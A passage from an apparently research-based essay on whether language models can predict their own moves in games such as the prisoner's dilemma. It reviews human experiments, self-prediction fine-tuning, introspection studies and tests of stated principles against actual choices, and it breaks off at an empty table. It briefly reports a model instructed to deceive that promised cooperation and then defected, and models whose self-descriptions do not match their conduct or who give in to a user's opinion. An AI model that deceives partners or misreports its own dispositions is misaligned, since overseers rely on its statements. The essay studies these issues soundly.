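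The effect of extra reflection is harder to test. Brosig and colleagues suggested that the 2000 experiment found no gap because everyone played both roles, which may have made them think more carefully from the start. But when Charness and Rabin repeated many of their games with each person in a single role, none of 18 comparisons showed a significant change. If thinking through many situations distorted people's answers, longer questionnaires should produce larger gaps. In the survey, all four clear differences came from experiments that asked for at most two responses, and none came from the 16 that asked for more.

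How people are asked for a plan can matter more than how long the plan is. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had the same people play six such games in three ways: turn by turn, by stating in advance what they would do at every turn, and by naming only the turn at which they would take the pot.

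Answers to the last two questions give nearly the same information, but people who named a turn tended to stop later. The full set of answers matched turn-by-turn play in five of the six games. Hu and colleagues had predicted this from a theory in which people expect some opponents to choose at random. In turn-by-turn play, such an opponent with three turns has a 1/2 chance of taking the pot at the first turn. If the opponent picks at random from "first turn", "second turn", "third turn" and "never", the chance is 1/4. Passing then looks safer, so people pass for longer.

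Blount and Bazerman found an even larger effect of this kind in an ultimatum game over $10. When they asked responders for the smallest offer they would accept, the median answer was $5. When they asked about specific offers one by one, the median minimum was $2.50. A model asked for a single number may also overstate the minimum it would accept, so a series of specific offers would be a better test.

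Finally, people learn. Three of the survey's comparisons that used one-shot games found a difference, while only one of those with several rounds did, though this contrast is not significant. More direct evidence comes from a 60-round ultimatum experiment by Armantier, in which responders stated the minimum offer they would accept, saw the actual offer and could then change their minds. Just over half of all revisions came in the first ten rounds.

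Learning can also make a binding plan outdated. One of Romero and Rosokha's groups played 30 games with fixed rules and then returned to direct play. Cooperation rose from 56% in the last 20 fixed-rule games to 76% in direct play. Romero and Rosokha suggest that subjects had kept learning while they could only watch. One session ran out of time before the final stage, so the 76% comes from 26 of the group's 44 subjects, but the increase was still highly significant.

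### How closely individuals keep to their plans

Several experiments in the survey compare a person's plan with that person's later decisions. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre asked people whether they would insure their money at each of seven levels of wealth, then told them their actual level and let them reconsider. In a trust game by Fong and colleagues, the responder planned how much to return to a first player who had sent something of value, and could later change the amount for a small fee. Sonnemans had people search for the best price by hand and also write a rule for when to stop searching. Offerman and colleagues asked for both a strategy and a choice in a game where each player's earnings depended on their own choice and the next player's. In one version, the experimenters recommended grim trigger to the players.

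| Plan | Agreement with later decisions |
|---|---|
| Insurance at seven levels of wealth | 97% (61 of 63 people) |
| Rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma | 96% of moves |
| Minimum offer in an ultimatum game | 94% of decisions |
| Rule for when to stop searching | 92% of decisions |
| Strategy in Offerman's game | 90% (28 of 31 choices) |
| Amount to return in a trust game | 85% (68 of 80 people) |
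| Strategy in Offerman's game, with grim trigger recommended | 73% (22 of 30 choices) |

In a public goods game, Fischbacher and Gächter asked people in groups of four how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. The same people also played ten rounds in which they simply contributed. The mean contributions under the two methods were almost identical. Most people came within two tokens of their stated amount in at least seven of the ten rounds. Even with that two-token margin, the agreement is looser than in most of the table.

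What people say and what they play would sometimes differ even if nobody changed their mind. Fong and colleagues regarded their 15% as ordinary noise, citing an estimate by Harless and Camerer that people make errors in 15% to 25% of such choices. Half of the people who changed their amount raised it and half lowered it, as expected from noise.

People keep to their plans in roughly 85% to 97% of decisions under favourable conditions. They had usually made the plan shortly before the decision, and often had it in front of them or had to make an effort to depart from it. A language model that states its strategy in one conversation and plays in another has no such reminder. A comparable test would put the model's stated strategy in the prompt, and even then 90% agreement between the strategy and the model's play would match many of the human results.

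What people say they will play and what they play also agree least when a plan is hardest to carry out. Armantier's responders most often changed their minds when an offer fell just below their stated minimum. The players who departed from grim trigger had typically chosen it because the experimenters recommended it, then cooperated when the strategy required them to defect. A model that says it will play grim trigger but cooperates after a defection makes the same mistake as these players.

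## The case that models can foresee their own moves

Apart from the random draw of each token, a language model's move depends only on the prompt and the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Both are present when a researcher quotes a game prompt and asks the model how it would answer. People planning their response to a cheat have to guess how angry they will be, whereas a model has no later mood to predict. In principle, the model has all the information it needs to predict its own moves. It may still be unable to use that information, because producing an answer and describing it in advance are different tasks.

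### Training a model to predict itself

The main evidence that models can do both comes from Binder and colleagues. They first collected each model's ordinary answers to prompts from 12 datasets, ranging from number sequences and unfinished sentences to business dilemmas. They set the temperature to zero so that each prompt had one answer to predict. In a separate conversation, they quoted the prompt and asked the model to predict a property of its answer, such as its second character, whether it was an even number, or whether it favoured short-term gain. The model had to reply without reasoning in writing first, since it could otherwise write out its answer and read the property off it.

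Before any extra training, the models did about as well as a predictor that always guesses the most common answer. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, Llama 70B 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on about 30,000 questions about its own answers, paired with the correct replies. These questions came from six of the datasets. On the other six, accuracy rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o, 48.5% for Llama 70B and 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

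Some of this improvement came from the models becoming more willing to answer. The untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong prediction. Training could also have taught the models general patterns in their answers, which an outsider could learn just as well. The before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### The second model

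To separate self-knowledge from learned patterns, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same facts about the first. For instance, they trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour as they had used for Llama, then tested how well it predicted Llama's answers on the six unseen datasets.

| Model predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
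|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, so if Llama's predictions relied only on patterns in the training examples, GPT-4o should have found the same patterns and probably more. Llama is not simply better at this kind of question either, because GPT-4o beat it at predicting GPT-4o. Each model has its own weights, which its rival lacks, so Binder and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from privileged access. GPT-3.5's advantage was less than one percentage point, so the ability may require a fairly capable model.

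The researchers also tested whether more training examples or clearer questions would help GPT-4o predict other models. Its accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at roughly 35%. At that level, Llama's advantage in predicting itself would be about 13 points, instead of the 17 in the main comparison. The second test replaced "you" with "another model" in the questions, in case it was unclear whose behaviour GPT-4o should predict. This raised its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy.

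The argument still depends on how well the rival model predicts. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one model's failure to predict a fact doesn't prove that the fact can't be derived from the data. A model closely related to the target might predict it much better than GPT-4o predicted Llama, and Song and colleagues argue that this kind of similarity explains the whole effect.

### Predicted odds

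Training used only the single answer each model gave at temperature zero, so the examples did not show how often it would give a different one. Binder and colleagues tested whether the models could still predict those frequencies. They drew 20 answers and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1. For example, if a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, in percentage points, for two kinds of question.

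| Predictor | GPT-4o, second character | Llama, second character | GPT-4o, ethical stance | Llama, ethical stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, untrained | 18.3 | 23.0 | 45.6 | 24.8 |
| The other model, trained on the target's answers | 20.9 | 21.3 | 42.4 | 19.5 |
| The model itself, trained | 12.5 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 25.3 |

The ethical-stance questions are the closest to games, since they ask the model to choose between two actions, usually with its own gain on one side and someone else's on the other. GPT-4o's result on them is the most impressive in the table, but Llama's is the worst, because GPT-4o predicted Llama's choices better than Llama did. The average advantage across properties therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage on the choices that matter for games.

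These gaps can also be smaller than the average distance |q − p| across individual situations, because Binder and colleagues grouped answers with similar actual frequencies and averaged within each group before taking the difference. If a model cooperated 70% of the time in each of two situations and predicted 50% for one and 90% for the other, the gap would be zero, although both predictions were 20 points off.

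### Changing the behaviour

A model might learn a description of itself during training and keep repeating it. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning changed some of GPT-4o's answers to prompts it had not seen. They gave it no examples of predictions about its new behaviour.

On prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. The difference was larger for ethical stance, where 76% matched the new choice and 24% the old. These questions have only two possible replies, so random guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4 scored 92.4% on the same test.

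The results were weaker for Llama. Its predictions matched the new ethical stance 61.3% of the time, but on questions about whether its answer was in a given set of options, 69.6% still matched the old behaviour. Binder and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers made models lose the ability to predict themselves, although mixing in some self-prediction examples seemed to help in early tests. A developer who trains a model to predict its moves and later trains it on other data may have to repeat the self-prediction training.

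### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation. If asked for the second character of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount", the model would first work out internally that it would answer "Fuji" and then extract the "u". In a game, it would compute its move and then check whether that move has the property in the question. Both steps would have to happen before the model writes anything.

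If the models predict an answer by computing it afresh each time, that would explain why their predictions followed the changed behaviour, and why the trained models were fairly good at predicting their second and third most likely answers. It also fits their failures, most of which involved longer outputs. After training, Llama predicted the first word of its answer 67.3% of the time, the second 12.2% and the third 6.1%, though later words are harder to predict anyway because they depend on the earlier ones. In earlier experiments, models mostly failed to beat a baseline of always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a text, the main character's name in a story, or whether a film review would be positive.

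Output length does not explain other failures as easily. Even after training, GPT-4o could hardly predict whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" It scored about 54%, where guessing would give about 50%. The output is short, but the model has to simulate two turns, its own answer and then its reaction to the user's reply. A repeated game requires the same thing in every round after the first, which suggests that a model will predict its one-shot moves better than its response to a betrayal several rounds later. A researcher can make the later move easier to predict by including the full history in the question, so that the model has to predict only a single answer.

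The term *self-simulation* may also suggest more self-awareness than the evidence supports. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. Lindsey attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions, and doesn't think the results show that a model is aware of its own processing. Suppose one model has learned to sort business decisions by whether they are fair to customers, and another sorts them by legal risk. Each would apply its own categories both when deciding and when predicting its decision, so it would predict itself well without observing how it decides.

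Lindsey would therefore call this ability self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. In experiments, Lindsey inserted a pattern of activity representing a concept, such as text in capitals, into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even when the pattern was inserted at the best layer and strength.

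A model needs only self-modelling to forecast its own moves. If it correctly predicts that it will defect, the prediction is useful however the model arrived at it. Explaining why it will defect requires more than self-modelling, and Binder and colleagues' results don't support trusting such an explanation.

### Moves that follow reasoning

A one-letter move in the prisoner's dilemma should be easy for a model to predict by self-simulation. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted its ethical stance 86.8% of the time and whether its answer would be among the given options 92.3% of the time, both far above its average across all properties. But many current models reason at length before they move, and the move then depends on hundreds or thousands of words that the model would have to simulate at once.

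Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested predictions of this kind without any fine-tuning. They gave models 196 ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and measured three sets of probabilities over ten runs each: the model's choice after written reasoning, its immediate choice, and its immediate prediction of what it would choose after reasoning. They compared these using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If a model cooperates 80% of the time after reasoning, the divergence is 0.33 for an immediate cooperation rate of 40% and 0.03 for a prediction of 70%.

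GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its immediate choices to the choices it made after reasoning. A model can therefore give one answer immediately and still predict, without working through the problem, that it would answer differently after reasoning.

A less interesting explanation for this result is that asking a model to predict its considered choice may simply make its snap judgement more careful. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gives this some support. When the model predicted its choice, its attention spread more evenly over the text of the dilemma, and they conjecture that this produces a broader analysis. If so, a question such as "What would a careful adviser choose?" might work equally well.

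They also asked models to predict one another, and found that models predicted themselves better on average (p = 0.021). This comparison needed no training, so it avoids the worry that fine-tuning created the ability. However, it pooled the dilemmas with three different tasks, such as guessing a secret word from clues, so it does not establish that models are better at predicting their own choices between two actions.

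### Indirect tests in games

The direct test would be to ask a model to predict its move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, ultimatum game or public-goods game, then have it play in a separate conversation. No published experiment seems to do this and compare the model's accuracy with an outsider's, though several come close.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compared GPT-4o's choices and beliefs with people's in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. As second mover, GPT-4o often cooperated even after the first mover had defected. Asking GPT-4o to predict this choice would be a good test of whether it can foresee its own moves, because people generally retaliate and a forecast based on human behaviour would be wrong.

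Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had Google's Gemma 3 12B send messages to its opponent during a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Messages to an opponent can't replace private predictions, because a player may have reasons to mislead. When the researchers told the model to deceive, it usually promised to cooperate and then defected, and it may have foreseen those defections.

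The Second Chance Game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests whether a model can use a self-prediction without stating it. The model has to give a different answer from the one it would normally give, so it needs some prediction of its normal answer. When they changed their answers, most models usually switched to their second choice from an ordinary test. A model avoiding its predicted first choice would do this, but a model that just answered more randomly would also often pick its second choice.

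Games between copies of one model seem to offer another test of foresight, since a model that can predict its own move can also predict its copy's. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a study of about 53,000 games, knowing that the partner was a copy helped only in games that reward matching choices, and could hurt in games that required the players to choose differently.

Neither result reveals much about foresight. Two copies with the same habits will match even if neither predicts anything. When they need to choose differently, even a perfect prediction doesn't help, because a model that foresees its copy choosing A will switch to B, and the copy, reasoning identically, will switch too. How models behave towards their copies may also not depend on recognising themselves. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models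 cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

### A forecast from outside

Za and colleagues also provide a standard for self-predictions to beat. They analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and built a method that forecasts a model's behaviour after observing it in only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios. Its forecasts for other scenarios had an average R² of 0.51, and the best reached 0.70. R² is the share of the variation in behaviour that a forecast accounts for, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and one that always gives the average scores 0.

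An R² of 0.51 leaves plenty of room for improvement. If a model's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across situations, always guessing its average gives a typical error of 30 points. An R² of 0.51 reduces that error to 21 points, and an R² of 0.70 reduces it to 16, since the typical error is 30 × √(1 − R²). A model that could predict its own cooperation rate to within 10 points would be far more accurate than the outside method.

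The two forecasts use different information. The outside method is based on 5 to 10 observed plays by the model, while a model answering a hypothetical question may have no record of its earlier moves. The model's forecasts would be useful even if they only matched the outside method's, because a developer could ask the model instead of running the calibration scenarios. But privileged access would mean that the model has information about itself beyond the behavioural data. A fair test would therefore give the model the same calibration results and check whether its forecasts were then better than the outside method's.

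### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment could use 40 one-shot situations, made up of prisoner's dilemmas with various payoffs, ultimatum offers from $1 to $50 out of $100, and public-goods games with different returns. The researchers would record 50 moves in each situation, each in a fresh conversation. In another 50 conversations per situation, they would quote the same prompt and ask a yes-or-no question about the model's answer to it. They could ask whether the answer would leave both players with nothing in the ultimatum game, or whether the contribution would be more than half of the player's money in the public-goods game. The experiment would need 4,000 short replies per model, which is small by current standards.

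A test should include many situations in which models behave differently from one another, so that a model can't score well by predicting what models generally do. In one suitable case, Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed some models in opposite directions, so a forecast that treats all models alike must be wrong about some of them. A model that correctly predicted its own reaction would show knowledge of itself in particular.

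Other models would answer the same questions about the target, both with and without examples of its play. At least one of them should be closely related to the target, such as an earlier version, because a less similar model is too easy to outpredict. The score would be the average of |q − p| over the 40 situations.

The researchers could then add a sentence to the game prompt that changes the model's moves, as Pal and colleagues did, and quote the new prompt in the prediction question. If the model predicts by simulating its answer, its prediction should change along with its move. If it relies on a fixed description of itself as cooperative, it will keep predicting cooperation while it defects. For a model that reasons before it plays, the researchers would record its moves after reasoning but ask for its predictions without reasoning, as in the ethical dilemmas. They should also ask,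 as a control, what a careful player would choose, since a model could predict its reasoned moves well just from information about how careful players behave.

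## The case that self-descriptions say little about conduct

A model's self-descriptions and its moves in a game may be separate habits, learned from different material. On this view, a model might call itself cooperative because it learned from text in which people and AI assistants describe themselves, and from later training that rewarded agreeable answers. The same model might defect in a game because it learned to play from stories about people playing games and from textbook game theory problems whose solution is to defect. Ordinary training never compares the two habits, so it doesn't correct a model whose self-descriptions and moves disagree.

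People's conduct can correct their self-descriptions. Someone who claims to be patient and then shouts at a cashier will probably remember it, whereas a model normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. The view is also consistent with the fine-tuned models of Binder and colleagues, since fine-tuning supplied the comparison between self-description and conduct that ordinary training lacks. If the view is right, models should also make moves that differ from the ones they announced, and give reasons that had little to do with their moves.

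### Personality questionnaires

A model's self-descriptions can be very stable even if they are separate from its conduct. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models two standard questionnaires. One measures the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the other measures self-regulation, or how well someone controls themselves and pursues goals. After instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, the models' scores varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-regulation than before, and the traits mostly correlated as they do in people.

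Twelve instruction-trained models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some cards earned points and others lost them. They also took a word-association test for stereotypes, rated their confidence in factual answers, and answered moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed with them. Traits were expected to relate to behavior in the same direction as in studies of people, where extraverts, for instance, tend to take more risks.

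Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. Across all links, significant or not, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43% to 50% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%, and only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers analysed each model separately, so the differences in its scores came from three system prompts, three temperatures and repeated runs. A rise in a model's extraversion score from 3.4 to 3.6 between runs gives little reason to expect it to turn over more cards the second time. A model can also accurately report that it is talkative and still play cautiously. Its behaviour would then differ from a pattern found in people, but the report would still be true.

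The persona experiment is more convincing because it deliberately changed the self-descriptions. The researchers told some models to be agreeable, then tested whether those models could be identified from their agreeableness scores or their behavior. In one comparison, an agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by about 50, while a difference of one standard deviation in how often it gave in to the user multiplied them by 1.03. A self-regulation persona likewise raised self-regulation scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

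Personality instructions can change how a model plays when the trait relates more directly to the choice. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) describes a method for adjusting the strength of a trait as a model generates text. In a dictator game, where the model decides how much of $100 to share with an anonymous coworker, raising honesty-humility increased sharing, while changing emotionality made no difference. People show the same pattern. The result counts against a general rule that personas change only what a model says, though it doesn't establish that a model's unprompted self-description predicts its giving.

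### Traits, intentions and specific moves

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that the correlation rarely exceeds 0.20, which corresponds to 4% of the variation in behaviour. People's intentions to do a specific thing predict the act better, with a correlation of about 0.47, or 22% of the variation.

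Traits predict average behavior better than they predict single acts. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.2 with any single act, and different acts correlate with one another at 0.1. The trait's correlation with the average of 20 acts is then 0.2 × √(20/2.9), or about 0.53. A cooperativeness questionnaire could therefore predict a model's average play over many games reasonably well and still be nearly useless for predicting its next move.

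Kocielnik and colleagues compared trait questions with questions about a particular task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. They questioned each of 11 models both in the same conversation as the task and in a separate one. The table gives the correlations between the task-specific answers and behaviour.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
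|---|---|---|
| Rating confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Turning over cards | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the first three tasks, the best Big Five trait reached only 0.06 to 0.07 even in the same conversation, so the specific questions were much better predictors. The negative correlations in the last row mean that models whose answers expressed stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes tended to produce more of them.

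The correlation in the second row collapsed because the models behaved differently in the two settings. They stated fairly similar intentions in both, but how they treated the user's opinion in one setting was unrelated to how they treated it in the other. Asking the models about a policy had changed what they did. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

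These results support the second view more than the comparison with people suggests. The models matched the human figure when their stated intentions were still in their context, and mostly fell short when they weren't. But an intention to play "carefully" is vague. A model that rates its cooperativeness at 6 out of 7 could cooperate in 60% of games or 95%, and the rating doesn't indicate how it responds to a betrayal. If it instead predicts that it will cooperate 80% of the time in a quoted situation and does so 30% of the time, the error is 50 percentage points, which can be measured without a theory of personality.

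The tasks may also have had too little to do with the questions. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* by building the tasks from the questionnaire. They rewrote its statements as claims about the advice a model gives, such as recommending that people try to see the other side when they are upset with someone. They then turned each statement into scenarios with one action that fitted it and one that didn't, and kept only the scenarios that three people had approved. In one scenario, Grok 4 advised a user to book a discounted trip to Iceland when the user had five minutes to buy it and hadn't checked their savings.

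The comparison with self-reports used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, to avoid cases with an obviously right answer. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Those two midpoints aren't really comparable, since a generally cautious adviser might still favour acting quickly in dilemmas where waiting does harm. A better test is whether models that rate themselves as more impulsive give more impulsive advice than other models. Often they didn't. Traits predict single acts poorly, but that can't explain this result, because the advice scores averaged many scenarios for each trait. Some of it may be explained by the models' similar self-ratings, which make the models hard to rank reliably.

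### Stated principles and forced choices

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about their principles, which is more direct than asking about personality. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters, and added ten paraphrases of each. A model's stated preference for a principle was the share of the 11 versions in which it chose that principle. They then put the model in concrete situations with two options, each meant to represent one of the competing principles, and changed one detail at a time. The deviation was the absolute difference between the stated preference and the share of situations in which the model chose the same principle. A model that chose a principle in 9 of the 11 versions of a question and 5 of 10 situations would have a deviation of 0.32.

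The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On reciprocity, the category closest to repeated games, the deviation was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.29 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, though it did make choices in concrete situations.

Each principle had only about five situations, so these averages are noisy. A model that chose a principle with 70% probability on every prompt of either kind would still show an average deviation of roughly 0.2 by chance.

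Some of the recorded deviations also aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to swerve a car when that would kill one person instead of five. When swerving would kill two, it chose not to. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, but the general question was only about sacrificing one. The model also agreed that pay should reflect contribution, but the test question was why a colleague who had contributed less wanted equal bonuses. GPT-4.1 blamed self-interest when the colleague requested them, and cited the difficulty of measuring performance when "you" did. This is a double standard, but it doesn't contradict the model's stated view, because the model never had to decide anyone's pay.

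Gu and colleagues' method would suit games if the question were about the same act the model then had to choose. A researcher could ask whether the model cooperates after one defection, then show it game histories with exactly one defection. If its response changed with the payoffs or the number of rounds left, the stated principle would be incomplete, and the researcher could ask about those details too.

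### Questions asked during a game

The closest evidence on this comes from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Six copies of a model start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability *p*. When each player contributes an equal share of 20 and the group reaches the target, each keeps 20. A player who contributes nothing keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average if the group misses the target, which is more than 20 when *p* is below 50%.

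In rounds 1, 5 and 10, the researchers asked one player, in a separate call, which of these two plans earned more on average. They kept the answers out of the game. The table compares the answers with that player's total contributions.

| Model | Said contributing nothing pays more, at 10% risk | At 90% risk | Units contributed at 10% risk | At 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 20.2 | 21.4 |
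| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 3% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 7% | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 100% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 77% | 67% | 32.8 | 34.4 |

The first three models nearly always changed their answers correctly as the risk changed, but hardly changed their contributions. Qwen3's answers always favoured contributing nothing, but it typically paid its share for nine rounds and skipped the last. Its groups paid almost the full amount needed to reach the target and still missed it.

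Huynh and colleagues suggest that a question may prompt a model to calculate, while a request to act triggers a default. This is close to the idea of separate habits, but their data don't test this explanation. One alternative is risk aversion. A player who badly wants to avoid ending with nothing could know that keeping the money pays more on average and still prefer 20 units for certain. But risk aversion can't explain contributions when the risk is zero, and every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed at least 18 units even then.

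The prompt also didn't include the player's goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4. At 10% risk, both still contributed about 20. Luna's contributions fell to 7.7 at 10% risk and stayed at 20.1 at 90%, so they now rose with the risk, as its earlier answers had.

More importantly for self-prediction, nobody asked the models how much they would contribute. Claude could have correctly answered "20 units" and also identified contributing nothing as the more profitable move. The experiment is therefore evidence against inferring a model's move from its judgment of which move is best. It did not test whether a model can predict its own move, but adding "How much will you have contributed by the end?" to the same separate calls would have done so.

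### The argument against privileged access

On the second view, self-descriptions could still be right about as often as an outsider's guess, if models answer from general knowledge of how models behave. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models. For pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, they measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. They did the same for pairs of words that could continue a text.

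If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, which made this a strict test. Each of these models' answers matched the other's probabilities about as well as its own. In the grammar test, a model's answers correlated only weakly even with its own probabilities, never above 0.25.

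This is the basis for Song and colleagues' objection that similarity could explain the self-prediction advantage, since Binder and colleagues had no twin to rule that out. The objection is good, but Song and colleagues asked the models which sentence is better English. Asking which sentence they would be more likely to write would have been closer to Binder and colleagues' questions. People who say "between you and I" may know that it is considered wrong, so their answer to a grammar question would be a poor guide to their speech without being a failure of self-knowledge. Song and colleagues also did not train the models to predict their own behavior, so their result mainly applies to models without that training.

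In a second experiment, described in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025), a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature setting was high or low. Comşa and Shanahan counted a correct answer as a minimal form of introspection if the temperature had helped cause it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can report a fever correctly, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

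Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four models for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence. A model was no better at judging its own temperature than other models were at judging it. Song and colleagues therefore propose that a report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. By that standard, a model that reads a record of its own games and concludes that it retaliates has not introspected.

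However, temperature is unusually hard for a model to infer. The software applies it after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the model can detect it only through the resulting text. A model predicting its own move doesn't have this problem, because it already has the prompt and the weights.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The model must have privileged access, which the paper defines as using information from the model's internal states that the input alone doesn't provide. It must also represent something *about* those states, instead of merely using them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be accurate without meeting the second condition.

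Researchers re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from the models' own internal activity. A simple classifier did as well or better using only the numerical codes for the input words, before the model had processed them. When the researchers used labels that no longer tracked the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

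They also extended Lindsey's experiment, in which models had to detect a concept inserted into their internal activity. In the new condition, they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could often tell an insertion from an ordinary trial, but they also reported insertions when only the prompt had changed. When the models were given a third option, that the prompt had been manipulated, they still couldn't reliably tell a changed prompt from an insertion, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

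The first condition matters for games because many moves, such as cooperating after mutual cooperation, are predictable from the prompt alone. The second matters less because self-simulation, which Singh and colleagues accept would meet the first condition but not the second, is enough to forecast a defection. Even a model with no privileged access could correctly forecast one, if its twin would have made the same correct forecast.

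## The case that wording produces the gap

A prediction can be wrong because the predictor lacks self-knowledge, or because the question and the game describe the same situation in different words. People's choices in a game can depend heavily on its name. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had 48 Stanford students play a seven-round prisoner's dilemma, which they called the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others. The payoffs were identical, but about two-thirds of the players cooperated in the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game.

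Dormitory advisers who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate and who would defect. Their predictions did not separate the cooperators from the defectors, and the game's name mattered far more than the advisers had expected. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, had similar results.

The argument goes further for language models, because a model's weights determine its response to every possible prompt, and no one prompt reveals its real strategy better than any other. If a model cooperates when the game is described neutrally and defects when the description mentions winning, the question "Do you cooperate?" has no single answer. A model's self-prediction and its move are responses to different prompts. On this view, a difference between them needn't be a mistake, because the model had no single strategy to report.

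The prediction question and the game prompt differ even when the question quotes the game prompt. The question usually addresses the model as an AI system, while the game addresses it as a player. The question may also require a yes or no where the game requires a number, or mention strategies and goals that the game leaves out. If such details change how models play, they could also make a model's predictions differ from its moves.

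### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues tested nine such changes by adding one sentence at a time to their prisoner's dilemma prompt and measuring each model's five cooperation probabilities again. The table gives the named strategy closest to each result. Forgiver defects only when the other player has just exploited it.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
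|---|---|---|---|---|---|
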